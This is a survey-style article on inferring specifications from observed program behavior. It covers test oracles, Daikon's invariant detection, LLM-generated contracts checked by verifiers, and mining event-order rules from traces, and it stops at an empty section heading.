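# Inferring specifications from observed behavior when no design documentation exists

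## What is a specification, and what can be recovered when none was written?

Specification inference is a group of software engineering techniques for working out, from a system's behavior alone, the rules it follows. Engineers use it when nobody wrote those rules down, or when the document is missing or out of date. The typical user is an evaluator: a tester, a security auditor, or an engineer who must replace an old controller without breaking whatever depends on it. The evaluator has a running system but no design document, and must decide what to test.

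Software often has no written specification. Most of industry rarely produces models along with its systems, as Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues (2026) observe in *A research agenda for active automata learning*, and old systems with no clear specification still do crucial work. A replacement should keep the old system's good properties, which is hard to ensure when nobody has listed them. Harder, Mellen and Ernst (2003) noted in *Improving Test Suites via Operational Abstraction* that very few programs have a formal specification and that most lack even assert statements, the one-line checks that a programmer can leave in the code. Specifications also go out of date quickly "when they exist at all", according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues.

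### Desired behavior and observed behavior

A specification is a statement of what a system should do, against which people can judge its behavior. It need not be mathematical. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a phone app that filters out call centers. Users want fewer annoying calls, and the specification turns that wish into requirements: the app must keep a blacklist of call-center numbers, update it every N days, check each incoming call against it, and refuse calls from listed numbers. An app that lets a blacklisted number through is faulty, even if its code is well written.

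Formal specifications often consist of preconditions and postconditions. A precondition must hold when a program calls a procedure, and a postcondition must hold when the procedure returns. For a square-root procedure, the precondition is that the input is not negative, and the postcondition is that the result multiplied by itself equals the input.

A tool can also derive preconditions and postconditions from runs of a program. Harder, Mellen and Ernst call the result an operational abstraction. It has exactly the same form as a formal specification, but it describes what the program did in those runs, whether or not anyone intended it. A specification describes desired behavior and is meant to be written before the code.

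Their example is a procedure that computes the absolute value of a number *x*. Suppose a simple inference tool is given one call, with the input 5. It reports the precondition *x* = 5 and the postcondition that the procedure returns *x*. After a second call, with the input 1, the precondition loosens to *x* ≥ 1 and the postcondition stays the same. This description would also fit a procedure that returns its input unchanged. A call with −1 shows that the sign can change. After calls with −6 and 0, the tool reports no precondition and three postconditions: for *x* ≥ 0 the result is *x*, for *x* ≤ 0 the result is −*x*, and the result is never below 0. These match the textbook definition of absolute value. Each description was true of the runs it was based on, and the descriptions changed because runs were added, while the procedure stayed the same.

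So the quality of an operational abstraction depends on the runs, and Harder and colleagues state that its properties are likely but not guaranteed to hold in general. But better runs do not turn it into a specification. If the procedure had a fault and returned 7 for the input −7,000, a tool that observed enough calls would correctly include that result in its description of what the procedure does.

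For the philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner, whether a description is a specification or a theory of a program depends on which one people correct when the description and the program disagree. In *Computational Intention*, Turner (2020) imagines someone who finds a program on a piece of paper, written in a language he does not understand. He finds a way to run it, tries a series of inputs, and hypothesizes that it computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The definition of the greatest common divisor is now his theory of the program, and if the next run contradicts it, he corrects the theory and leaves the program alone. If a customer had ordered a program for greatest common divisors, the same definition would be a specification, and a programmer would correct the code after the same contradiction. Turner had earlier described a specification as having "correctness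 jurisdiction over an artefact", a jurisdiction that people confer on it.

They can confer it late. Turner describes developers who build up a theory of what their clients want, revise it until everyone agrees, and from then on treat it as the rule for the software. An evaluator could do the same with a description that came out of a system's behavior: read it, decide that the system ought to go on behaving this way, and hold it to that. The authority would then come from the evaluator's decision. The runs only supplied the wording. (The traffic goes the other way too. Clients revise specifications that turn out to be too expensive, physically impossible, or a poor rendering of what they wanted.)

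A *recovered specification* is any rule set or model that someone infers from behavior. The name is intuitive but slightly overstated, because a recovered specification is only an operational abstraction until someone has grounds to endorse it.

### What the methods observe and what they return

Specification inference usually starts from a trace, the recorded sequence of events or values from one run of a system. A cash machine's trace might be "card in, PIN accepted, 50 withdrawn, card out." The machine is a black box to its customers, who can see its inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. Vaandrager (2017) notes in *Model Learning* that children learn to use a smartphone or a microwave oven without a manual, by pressing buttons and watching what happens. Specification inference automates parts of this process, and its methods fall into three families according to what they observe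 and what they return.

**Rules about values.** A tool records the values of variables at chosen points in a program, typically where a procedure starts and returns, and reports the relationships that held in every observed run. Each is called a likely invariant, a relationship presumed to hold whenever the program reaches that point. From the cash machine's software, the tool might recover the rule that the new balance equals the old balance minus the amount withdrawn. The best-known tool of this kind is Daikon, which Harder and colleagues used in their experiments.

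**Rules about the order of events.** The tool reads traces of events, often the calls that a program makes to a software library, and looks for regular sequences. In the cash machine example, the card always came before the PIN, and the PIN before the money. Ammons, Bodik and Larus (2002), in *Mining Specifications*, called this specification mining. Their tool condensed frequent patterns of interaction into small state machines, on the assumption that a working program is debugged well enough to give strong hints of the correct protocol. Bodik's project page, *Specification Mining*, states the assumption as "Common behavior is correct behavior" and calls it probabilistic. This is a bolder position than that of Harder and colleagues, because it infers what programs should do from what they do. Ammons and colleagues still wanted a programmer to examine and refine the mined state machines before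 anyone used them to hunt for bugs.

**State machines built by querying.** Passive learning works from a fixed set of existing traces. In active automata learning, the learner chooses inputs, observes the outputs and refines a hypothesis about the system's internal state machine. The result is usually a Mealy machine, which has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and two functions. One function maps each pair of state and input to an output, and the other maps the same pair to the next state. For example, a cash machine that holds a card but has not yet received a PIN might respond to a request for money with a refusal and stay in the same state.

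The active learner uses two kinds of query. In an output query, it sends the system a sequence of inputs and observes the outputs (researchers call this a membership query when the answer is yes or no). In an equivalence query, it asks whether its current hypothesis matches the system on all inputs, and the reply is either "yes" or a counterexample. A real cash machine can respond to output queries but not directly to equivalence queries. Practitioners approximate an equivalence query by conformance testing, in which they derive tests from the hypothesis and check whether the system behaves as predicted.

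An evaluator's access to the system determines whether they can use passive or active learning. Passive learning needs only an archive of logs, but the resulting model covers only behavior that occurred during recording. According to Vaandrager, active learning provides a model of a component's full behavior. It requires the ability to send the system arbitrary inputs and return it to its initial state between experiments, which is easy with a microwave oven but harder with a bank's live payment system.

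In 1956 Edward Moore posed the problem of learning a finite automaton from experiments on it, gave an exponential algorithm, and proved that no method could avoid exponential growth. In 1972 Alan Biermann and Jerome Feldman published a method for constructing finite-state machines from samples of their behavior. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner who can ask equivalence queries as well as membership queries needs a number of queries only polynomial in the size of the machine, and the most efficient learning algorithms still follow her scheme. Michael Ernst and colleagues began to infer rules about program values in 1999, and "Mining Specifications", by Ammons, Bodik and Larus, followed in 2002. The literature is scattered because several communities came to the same problem separately. According to Vaandrager, control theorists call it system identification, computational linguists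 call it grammatical inference, and security researchers coined the term protocol state fuzzing.

### Test oracles

A test needs both an input and a test oracle, which decides whether the outcome is right or wrong. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that identifies leap years. Every fourth year is a leap year, except for century years that are not multiples of 400. The function correctly returns "false" for 1900, but a tester can confirm this only by knowing from some other source that 1900 was not a leap year.

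A tester can check a leap-year program against a calendar. Many programs have no such reference, and the difficulty of knowing the right outcome of a test is called the oracle problem. It is clearest in a program written to compute a number nobody knew, because anyone who could check the result would not have needed the program.

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In a 1981 passage reproduced by the testing consultancy DevelopSense, he described it as an "external mechanism" for checking output and gave as examples tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results, and informal descriptions of design and requirements. Whether a recovered specification can serve as an oracle is open to dispute because it is derived from the program under test, while all of Howden's examples come from outside it.

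Barr and colleagues formally define an oracle *D* as a function that accepts or rejects a sequence *a* of test activities, which are things done to the system and responses observed. *D* may be partial, giving no verdict on some sequences. They compare it with the ground truth *G*, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer but is unavailable except in trivial cases. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable (*D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*)), and complete if it accepts everything acceptable (*G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*)). In general, no oracle is both sound and complete.

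*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) illustrates both ways an oracle can fail with a function that must return a sorted version of a list and leave the original unchanged. Suppose the programmer sorted the original in place. A tester who copies the expected behavior from the code will accept this fault, so the oracle is unsound. Suppose another tester requires a particular order among items that rank equally, although nobody specified one. That oracle is incomplete because it will reject a correct program and raise a false alarm, a reported violation that is not a fault.

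In their survey, Barr and colleagues sort research on test oracles by where the oracle comes from. Some oracles rest on a written specification. Others are implicit, like the knowledge that a crash is bad in almost any program. Testers derive a third kind from other artifacts, such as documentation, earlier versions or recorded runs, and this kind includes specification mining and invariant inference. In the remaining cases, a person has to judge whether the program behaved correctly. Much of this research tries to do without a written specification. Of the 694 publications on oracles that the survey collected for 1978 to 2012, 245 dealt with derived oracles and 317 with specified ones.

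### Inputs and verdicts

"What should I test?" therefore contains two questions. One is which inputs to try. The other is whether the behavior that results is wrong.

Research has advanced further on generating test inputs than on checking outputs. When Barr and colleagues wrote, researchers had studied automatic input generation for nearly four decades and made many significant advances, but none of these dealt with checking the outputs against expected behavior. Language models have not closed the gap. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes generating executable inputs as increasingly practical, but generating checks that capture intended rather than observed behavior as still a fundamental challenge.

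*Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) points out that a useful input may carry a wrong expected output, and that an entirely correct test may fail to expose any faulty program. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system that AI wrote in full, along with the compiler that built it, describes a test that exercised a broken multiplication instruction but kept passing. The test wrote its arrays and read them back with the same wrong index formula, so the error didn't show.

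The leap-year function illustrates the difference between finding an input that exposes a fault and recognizing that the output is wrong. Suppose its programmer forgot the rule about centuries, so that it returns "true" for every year divisible by 4. A tester who tries 2023, 2024 and 2025 gets three right answers. Only a year like 1900 exposes the fault, and even then the tester sees only "true". A specification inferred from a few thousand runs of this same function might lead the tester to try 1900. Whether it could also show that "true" is wrong for that year is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

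## How are rules about a program's values inferred from its runs?

Recording a few thousand runs of a leap-year function produces a long table of years and answers. To infer rules from such a table, a tool needs a set of candidate rules and a way to eliminate most of them. Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues built for this purpose, checks every rule on a fixed list against the recorded values and keeps the ones that no value contradicts. Several later tools use the same method.

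### From recorded values to likely invariants

A companion program called an instrumenter first inserts code into the program under study. This code writes the values of the variables to a file each time the program enters or leaves a procedure and, optionally, each time it starts another round of a loop. The user then runs the altered program on a set of test inputs. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a short C procedure that adds *y* to a stored number and returns the new total. In one recorded call, the stored number starts at 2 and *y* at 1, and the stored number and the returned value are both 3 at the end. In the next call, the stored number goes from 13 to 14.

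Daikon then fills in templates, which are properties with blanks for variables, such as "_ is never zero" or "_ is less than _". The 2001 list has templates for single numbers (constants, ranges, remainders), for pairs and triples of numbers (orderings, linear relationships, functions such as the maximum) and for sequences (whether one is sorted, or is the reverse of another). Daikon tries each template on every variable, pair or triple that fits it. It also adds variables for quantities that the programmer never named, such as the length of an array, the sum of its elements, or the element at a position that some other variable holds. By 2007 the tool had 75 templates and 25 of these derived variables, according to *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007).

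Daikon keeps a candidate until a recorded sample contradicts it, then drops it for good. Each check takes little computation. For example, a linear relationship among three variables has three unknown coefficients, so three independent samples fix them, and checking each later sample takes only a little arithmetic. Because most false candidates fail early, the total amount of computation depends mainly on how many candidates survive.

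For the C procedure, one surviving property is that the returned value equals the stored number, which is correct. Two others are that *y* is 1 and that the stored number goes up by 1. The procedure adds whatever *y* it receives, so these two hold in the trace only because every recorded call passed 1.

### The test against coincidence

A property that has been checked against only a few samples may hold by chance. For each property that no sample contradicts, Daikon therefore computes the probability that the same pattern would appear by chance, and it reports the property only if that probability is below a limit.

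Suppose the recorded values of *x* spread over a range of *r* whole numbers that includes 0, yet *x* was never 0. If every number in the range were equally likely, one sample would miss 0 with probability 1 − 1/*r*, and *s* samples would all miss it with probability

(1 − 1/*r*)^*s*.

Daikon reports a property only if the probability that it held by chance is below a limit, which was 0.01 in the 2001 experiments. If *x* ranges over ten numbers including zero, the probability that 20 samples contain no zero by chance is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so Daikon does not report *x* ≠ 0. After 44 samples without a zero, the probability falls to 0.0097 and Daikon reports the property. With a range of 100 numbers, this would take 459 samples.

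Ernst and colleagues state that the limit only decides whether a property is worth showing to the user. Meeting it doesn't make the property 99 percent likely to be true. The calculation also assumes that all values in the range are equally likely, which may not hold for real test inputs. If the testers never thought of passing 0, more of the same tests will only lower the calculated probability. With a limit of 0.01 and millions of candidates, thousands of coincidental properties could be reported, so the 2001 paper recommends a much smaller limit for actual use.

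Finally, Daikon removes properties that follow from others. If *x* always lies between 7 and 13, Daikon doesn't need to report that it is never 0. In *Quickly Detecting Relevant Program Invariants*, Ernst, Czeisler and colleagues (2000) counted how many candidate properties each step removed for tcas, a 136-line C program often used in testing research. Daikon checked about 5.5 million candidates, and the recorded values contradicted 99.6 percent of them. The test against coincidence removed another 10,694, and 9,985 were redundant. That left 3,008 properties, or about 22 per line of code.

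### Summing an array

Judging such a list requires knowing what it should contain. *The Science of Programming*, a textbook by David Gries, derives small programs from formal specifications, so each program comes with rules to check the list against. One program adds up the elements of an array *B* of length *N* and stores the total in *S*, using a counter *I* that moves along the array. Gries specified a precondition, a postcondition and a loop invariant, which is a property that holds at the start of each pass through the loop.

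Ernst and colleagues ran this program on 100 random arrays, each containing 7 to 13 numbers from −100 to 100. The table shows the main properties that Daikon reported.

| Point in the program | Reported property | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | *N* is the length of *B* | Missing from Gries's specification, though correctness depends on it |
| Entry | *N* is between 7 and 13 | Describes the test data; implies Gries's precondition *N* ≥ 0 |
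| Entry | Every element of *B* is at least −100 | Describes the test data |
| Exit | *S* is the sum of *B* | Gries's postcondition |
| Exit | *N* and *B* have not changed | True of the program, but not in Gries's specification |
| Loop | *S* is the sum of the first *I* elements | Part of Gries's loop invariant |

There were a few oddities too, such as the property that *N* never equaled the last element of *B*.

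The researchers then ran the same program on 100 arrays from a different distribution, with the same average length but a long tail of larger arrays and values. The ranges disappeared, *N* ≥ 0 replaced "between 7 and 13", and the output was almost exactly what Gries had written. So the limits of 7 and 13 came from the random number generator. The first list did not distinguish these limits from the postcondition, since both had held in all 100 runs and passed the statistical test. A reader could tell them apart only by knowing the program's purpose or by trying other arrays.

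The property that *N* is the length of *B* is a harder case, because the same code could also add up just the first *N* elements of a longer array. The researchers call the property crucial, and Gries had left it out by mistake. Daikon found it because the researchers had written test cases that followed the intent of the book, so the inferred rule reflects what they already knew about the program's purpose.

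The researchers tried Daikon on programs from two chapters of the book, and it recovered every formally specified precondition, postcondition and loop invariant. The programs were tiny, and the researchers wrote the tests themselves. They describe the exercise as a good first test but not a conclusive one.

### Changing an undocumented program

The second study in the 2001 paper had no known correct rules to compare the results with. It used `replace`, a C program of 563 lines and 21 procedures, with no comments or other documentation. The program copies text and replaces whatever matches a search pattern. Its patterns could contain a star, meaning zero or more repetitions, but not a plus sign, meaning one or more. Two programmers, working together and independently of the researchers, set out to add support for the plus sign. Besides their usual tools, they had Daikon's output for 100 of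 the program's 5,542 test cases.

The program compiles each pattern and stores it in an array of 100 characters. The programmers were studying the procedure that handles the star, and they expected one position in this array, `lastj`, to always be smaller than another, `*j`, when the procedure started. Daikon reported only that `lastj` was smaller than or equal to `*j`. The programmers searched the recorded values for calls in which the two were equal and found several in which `*j` was 101 or more, which meant that long patterns were overrunning the array without any error message. Apparently nobody had noticed this before, despite the 5,542 test cases.

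Inferred invariants led the programmers to this fault in a real program. Daikon listed "smaller or equal" as a property of the program, in the same form as all the others, and did not report it as a fault. The programmers recognized the problem because they had expected a stronger property and knew how long the array was. To continue without first fixing the fault, the researchers removed the test cases that exposed it and computed the invariants again.

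Other properties saved the programmers some reading. Two inputs to the pattern-compiling procedure never varied, so the programmers could ignore its more general uses. Two procedures had been called equally often, but this was because none of the 100 test cases had made the program take a certain branch. After the change, the invariants for most of the program stayed the same, which was some evidence that the new code had not changed how the old code behaved.

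The study covered only one task by one team, and no second team did the task without Daikon for comparison. Ernst and colleagues concede that the programmers could have learned all the same things through careful reading, text searches and a debugger.

### What templates and runs leave out

Daikon cannot report a property that none of its templates can express. In 2001 it had no templates for linear relationships among four variables or for the rules that govern a red-black tree, a common way of keeping data sorted. The researchers left these out to limit computation and complexity. Users can add their own templates, but they must first suspect that a property of that form exists.

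*SpecFuzzer*, the tool in *Fuzzing Class Specifications* (2022), loosens this restriction. It generates candidate properties at random from a grammar and uses Daikon to filter them. Developers can edit the grammar to get different kinds of properties. Random generation produces many candidates, and the filter removes only those that the test suite contradicts. SpecFuzzer therefore groups and ranks the rest, partly by mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to a program to see which checks fail.

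The other limit is that Daikon infers rules only from the runs it observes. Ernst and colleagues' 2007 paper illustrates this with StackAr, a Java class that implements a stack, a pile of items in which the last one added is the first to come off. Daikon reported that no item on the stack was ever null, Java's marker for "no object". The class doesn't require this, but the tests had never put a null on the stack. Daikon also reported that no stack had been created with a negative capacity, which is a real requirement because the code fails if the capacity is negative. The two properties look alike in the output, and the researchers could explain the difference because they had the code. They still count the first property as useful, since it exposes a gap in the tests.

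Existing test suites may not be good enough for inferring these rules. Chircop, Colombo and Micallef (2017) wanted to help industrial engineers improve their specifications by inferring a second version from the engineers' existing tests. Their first experiments with Daikon gave unsatisfactory results, and they then studied which attributes of a test suite affect the quality of the inferred specification.

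### Comparison with what programmers write

Programmers in most languages don't write preconditions and postconditions, so there is little to compare Daikon's output with. Eiffel programmers do write them in their code, where they are known as contracts. The tool *CITADEL* connects Daikon to Eiffel. *Contracts written by people, contracts written by machines* (Meyer, 2009) describes this as the first application of Daikon to a language in which programmers can write contracts. Researchers could then ask whether Daikon infers the same contracts that a programmer would write.

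In *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009) ran Daikon on 25 classes from sources that included widely used libraries and students' code. Daikon inferred more than 19,500 clauses, including about five times as many relevant ones as the programmers had written. But it found only around 60 percent of the programmers' clauses, and around a third of the clauses it inferred were incorrect or irrelevant, which would leave about 6,500 to weed out.

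The programmers' contracts are an imperfect measure of intent, since the study found that such contracts are usually partial and occasionally wrong. The programmers would probably have agreed with many of the extra clauses but had not bothered to write them. The missing 40 percent are more troubling for an evaluator with no documentation, because somebody thought these properties worth stating, and in an undocumented system nobody would know they were absent. Polikarpova and colleagues conclude that inference can strengthen human-written contracts but cannot replace them.

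### Can people pick out the correct properties?

If a third of the inferred properties are wrong, the method depends on someone's ability to identify them. Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, tested this ability with 30 students in two studies, one with graduate students and one with undergraduates. Each student received one of three small Java classes: StackAr, a matrix class or a polynomial class. Daikon had inferred properties for each class from 1,000 random tests, and between 65 and 83 percent of them were correct. The students first studied the code for 20 to 25 minutes and wrote five invariants of their own. They then went through the printed code and marked each of Daikon's 84 to 127 properties as correct or incorrect.

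The researchers first had to determine which properties were correct. They tried to falsify each one with 100,000 random tests and with a second random tester that ran for 24 hours. Three of them then examined the remaining properties and accepted a property as correct if none of them could show it was false.

The students misjudged many properties, on average 9 to 32 percent of the correct ones and 26 to 59 percent of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and the study. Undergraduates who worked on StackAr recognized only 41 percent of the incorrect properties, fewer than they would have by random guessing. Daikon had produced 55 correct and 30 incorrect properties for this class. At the undergraduates' average rates, a student would discard 14 of the correct properties and keep about 18 of the incorrect ones, which would lower the share of incorrect properties only from 35 percent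 to about 30 percent.

Staats and colleagues examined whether the mistakes could be explained by the complexity of the programs, the form of the properties, or the students' grades and experience, but no single factor accounted for them. The groups were small, with three to seven students per class, and the students were new to the code and short of time. Professionals who know their own program might do better.

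But the task was easier than an evaluator's in one respect, because the students did not have to decide whether the code did what it should. The researchers told them to assume that the program was right, so a property was "correct" if it matched the current code, and the students only had to compare it with source code they could read. The researchers left out preconditions because a precondition expresses what the author intended, which a tester cannot know.

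A static checker can do part of this comparison automatically. It examines code without running it and tries to prove that a property holds in every possible execution. Ernst and colleagues reported in 2007 that the checker ESC/Java could prove over 95 percent of Daikon's properties in their experiments. They also reported that users who had Daikon's output did significantly better at a verification task. Staats's group wanted to use a static checker to establish the right answers in their own study, but they tried about ten and none worked on their material.

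### Language models with a checker

Recent work still filters candidate properties, but generates them with a language model instead of a fixed list of templates. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Basic Specifications*, describe the usual arrangement as a cycle of guessing, verifying and refining. A language model reads a program and proposes properties, and a verification tool tries to prove them. If the proof fails, the system either deletes the properties that caused the failure or sends the tool's error report to the model and asks for a new version. Deletion is more efficient, but rewriting corrects more errors and yields more expressive specifications.

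A language model can propose properties that are not on a predefined list. For example, Chen and colleagues discuss a function that adds up the decimal digits of a number. Its specification can define "digit sum" recursively and require the function to return that value. Daikon's 2001 templates include no such property. This freedom is risky because some specification languages also allow axioms, which the verification tool accepts without proof. A false axiom can invalidate everything the tool then proves.

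Most of these systems give the language model the source code. Liu, Müller and colleagues (2026) withheld it in *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?*, so their study is closer to the situation of someone who can only watch a system run. The model writes a contract for a Java method from the method's name and parameters, the tests for it, and a record of selected values before and after each test.

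In one example, a method deposits money in an account. The test checks only that the balance rises by the right amount. The record also includes an internal checksum, which went from 7 to 162 after a deposit of 5, from 7 to 100 after a deposit of 3, and from 7 to 224 after a deposit of 7. The model inferred that the checksum grows by 31 times the deposit and added this rule to the contract. If a programmer later deleted the line that updates the checksum, the original test would still pass, but the code would violate the contract.

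Each proposed contract then goes through two checks. The consistency check uses bounded model checking, which searches all executions of the code up to a set limit, in this case five rounds of any loop. The contract fails if any of these executions violates it. It fails the observation-coverage check if it rules out anything the tests recorded. For example, a contract that permitted only deposits above 10 would fail because one test deposited 5. After a failure, the system sends the checker's feedback to the model, which has up to three attempts in all.

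Liu and colleagues tried this on 22 methods from a public benchmark, with GPT-5.4 writing the contracts. Eleven methods ended with a contract that passed both checks, seven on the first attempt. For nine others, the model used legitimate features of the specification language that the checker did not support. For the last two, the model ran out of attempts, and in both cases the checker had reported a failure without a useful counterexample. The results therefore reflect the checker's weaknesses at least as much as the language model's.

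The successes may not have come from the tests alone. The methods had names like `abs` and `bubbleSort`, which hint at what they do, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may have been trained on the benchmark or similar code. They plan to repeat the work with anonymized names and with unpublished industrial software. The consistency check needs the code, but the language model does not. The method therefore suits a company that wants to hide its code from an outside model, but someone evaluating another party's remote service could run only the observation-coverage check.

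### What a passed check establishes

A contract that passes both checks does not contradict the code within the search limit and allows every recorded test, but it may still be far too weak. An empty contract would pass, because no execution could violate it. Liu and colleagues instruct the model to avoid empty contracts and state that a specification's strength needs a separate assessment.

A complete proof, with no limit on the search, has the same weakness. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a C function that adds the first two numbers in an array and stores the sum at a location the caller chooses. A language model wrote a contract for the function, and a verification tool proved the contract in full. The contract requires the array to exist, although the function handles a missing array safely. It guarantees only that the function returns 0 or −1, and leaves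 out the sum.

A more advanced system produced a better contract, again with a full proof, but this contract allows the caller to store the result in the same place as the second number in the array. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the function overwrites the 5 with a 3 before reading it, and the result is 6 instead of 8. The proof is still valid because the contract never required 8. Zhou and colleagues can call 6 wrong only because they know the function is meant to add the two numbers.

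Checking against the code can remove a correct specification. The earlier absolute-value procedure, which wrongly returns 7 for −7,000, is an example. Given the name `abs`, a language model would probably propose the textbook definition. The consistency check would find −7,000 as a counterexample, and the system of Liu and colleagues would add it to the observations and prompt the model for a contract that allows it. This correction is right if the code is trustworthy, which they assume because they have in mind mature industrial software that has been in use for years. An evaluator who does not share the assumption would want to see the rejected definition and the input that refuted it, then decide whether the definition or the code was wrong.

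## How are rules about the order of events mined from recorded traces?

Daikon's rules describe the values of variables at one point in a program, so they cannot express that a program must open a file before reading it and close it afterward. Ammons and colleagues built their miner to find rules about order, which they regard as complementary to Daikon's. The miner analyzes how programs use an interface, the set of procedures that a library offers to other programs.

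The main example is a server that uses sockets, the endpoints of network connections. The server creates a socket, binds it to an address, listens on it and accepts connections. It reads and writes data on each connection, then closes it. At the end, it closes the original socket. The example program has a fault that makes it return early under a certain condition and leave the socket open. If the condition is rare, nearly all traces still show the correct order. A miner can therefore learn the rule from the ordinary traces, and a verification tool can then check every path through the code and find the early return.

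### Cutting traces into scenarios

The miner first records every call with its arguments and its result. In the server's trace, the call `socket` returns the number 7, which later calls use to identify the new socket. The first call to `accept` returns 8 for the first connection, and the second returns 10.

A whole trace is poorly suited to learning a state machine because it is long, and the learner's running time grows with the cube of the length of its input. A finite state machine also cannot count without limit. If a program reserves memory for *n* items with *n* calls to `malloc`, then releases it with *n* calls to `free`, no finite state machine can check that the two numbers match for every *n*. But if the miner follows one item at a time, the trace separates into *n* identical pieces, each with one `malloc` followed by one `free`.

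Ammons and colleagues call these pieces scenarios. The user picks a type of call to start from, such as `accept`. For each such call in the trace, the miner collects the calls linked to it through shared values, up to a set limit. The scenario for the first connection contains nine calls, from `socket` to the `close` of connection 8, and leaves out everything on connection 10. The miner then replaces the numbers with standard names, so that both connections look alike, and puts calls whose order doesn't matter into a standard order. This step needs an expert to tell the miner, for each interface, which arguments change an object's state and which only use it.

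### Merging states

The next step turns the scenarios into a state machine. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, called state merging. The algorithm starts from a prefix tree, which has one state for every beginning of a trace in the data. It then merges pairs of states until no more merges are possible, and each merged state has the behavior of both originals.

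Suppose a miner has three scenarios from a file library:

- open, close
- open, read, close
- open, read, read, close

The prefix tree has seven states: the start, one after "open", one after "open, read", one after "open, read, read", and three end states. It accepts only these three scenarios, so it is just a compact record of them.

Under the k-tails rule, from Biermann and Feldman's 1972 method, two states merge if exactly the same sequences of up to *k* events can follow them. The table lists these sequences for the example.

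| Events so far | Can follow, *k* = 1 | Can follow, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | open | open; open–close; open–read |
| open | read; close | read; close; read–read; read–close |
| open, read | read; close | read; close; read–close |
| open, read, read | close | close |
| Any scenario that has ended | nothing | nothing |

With *k* = 1, the states after "open" and after "open, read" have the same continuations, so they merge. The read between them becomes a loop on the merged state. The resulting machine accepts "open", then any number of reads, then "close". It permits three reads in a row, which no trace contained.

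With *k* = 2, these states stay separate, because two reads can follow "open" but only one can follow "open, read". Only the end states merge, and the machine still accepts just the three observed scenarios.

Programs can read an ordinary file as often as they like, so the machine with *k* = 1 is right for a file library. If the library managed access codes that expired after two reads, the machine with *k* = 2 would be right, even though the three traces would be the same. With *k* = 0, all the states merge into one, and the machine accepts any events in any order. Researchers in process mining, which derives models from business logs, call this the "flower model" problem. As *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) explains, a model that accepts every order fits the data well but has low precision.

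Ammons and colleagues used a variant of k-tails that compares how likely two states are to produce the same sequences. It returns a machine with a count on each transition. A program called the corer then calculates how likely a sequence is to use each transition at all, and removes transitions whose likelihood is below a cutoff. Removing transitions with low counts wouldn't work, because a loop may run thousands of times in a trace that enters it only once. In one of their examples, the loop has a count of 10,000 and the only transition into it has a count of 5.

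### Learning from positive examples alone

The choice between the two file machines is a small case of a problem that E. Mark Gold analyzed in 1967. In his model, a learner receives examples from an unknown language, which is a set of sequences. The examples can come in any order, as long as every sequence in the language appears at least once. After each example, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every regular language, meaning every set of sequences that some finite state machine describes.

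The file example shows why. If a learner can identify every language of the form "open, at most *n* reads, close", a hostile teacher can keep showing it scenarios with no reads and one read until it guesses "at most one". The learner must eventually guess this, since it could be the true limit. The teacher then adds a scenario with two reads, waits for "at most two", and so on forever. Every number of reads eventually appears, so the examples fit the language "any number of reads", but the learner never settles on it. If a learner instead guessed "any number" early on and the true limit were two, no positive example would ever contradict the guess.

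A sequence of events may be missing from an archive of logs because the system forbids it or because nobody happened to trigger it. Collecting more of the same logs doesn't remove this ambiguity.

Labeled examples would help. According to Gold's abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner that is told whether each sequence belongs to the language can learn even a much larger class than the regular languages. The miner in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) requires both positive and negative traces, and searches for a formula that holds in all the positive ones and none of the negative ones. But ordinary logs have no such labels, and whoever adds them must already know which behavior is wrong.

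Real traces are also harder to learn from than Gold's examples because some of them contain bugs. Ammons and colleagues point out that if any trace might be faulty, every set of traces is compatible with every possible set of correct behaviors, so the miner has no basis for choosing. They use the assumption that common behavior is correct in place of the missing labels. Even with this assumption, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to come close to the true probabilities in general. Their learner has no such guarantee, but they found that it produced compact specifications in practice.

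Producing new valid sequences is easier than identifying the whole language. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) proves that a learner can always do the former in the setting of Gold and Angluin, even when an adversary chooses the examples. The result concerns what a learner can do eventually, with no limit on the number of examples, but it suggests that an evaluator needs to know less to produce new valid inputs than to say exactly which sequences are invalid.

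### The X11 experiment

Ammons and colleagues tested their miner on programs for X11, a window system for Unix computers. They chose a rule that X11's conventions manual states in English: a program that takes ownership of the selection, the mechanism behind copying and pasting, must pass along a timestamp from the event that triggered the change, such as a mouse click. One of the researchers ran each program for a few minutes, copying, pasting and trying other functions.

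When the researchers trained the miner on all the traces together, it failed to find the rule because several programs violated it. They then went through the programs one at a time, mining a specification from one program and checking the next program's trace against it. If the trace failed, an expert decided whether the program had broken the manual's rule. If it had not, the researchers added its trace to the training set and mined a broader specification.

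Of the 15 programs checked this way, four passed and 11 failed. Six failed because the mined specification was still too narrow. Three broke the rule harmlessly because they used the selection mechanism for their own communication, not for copying and pasting. The other two had real bugs. The final machine had six states and closely matched the English rule. The harmless violations also showed that the manual should have stated when the rule applies.

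The bugs were real, and the expert did not have to inspect the four traces that passed. But five of the 16 programs violated the rule, which was enough to make the miner fail until someone who had the manual removed their traces. Without the manual, the expert would have had 11 mismatches and no written rule to separate the two bugs from the rest.

### False alarms in 200 Java projects

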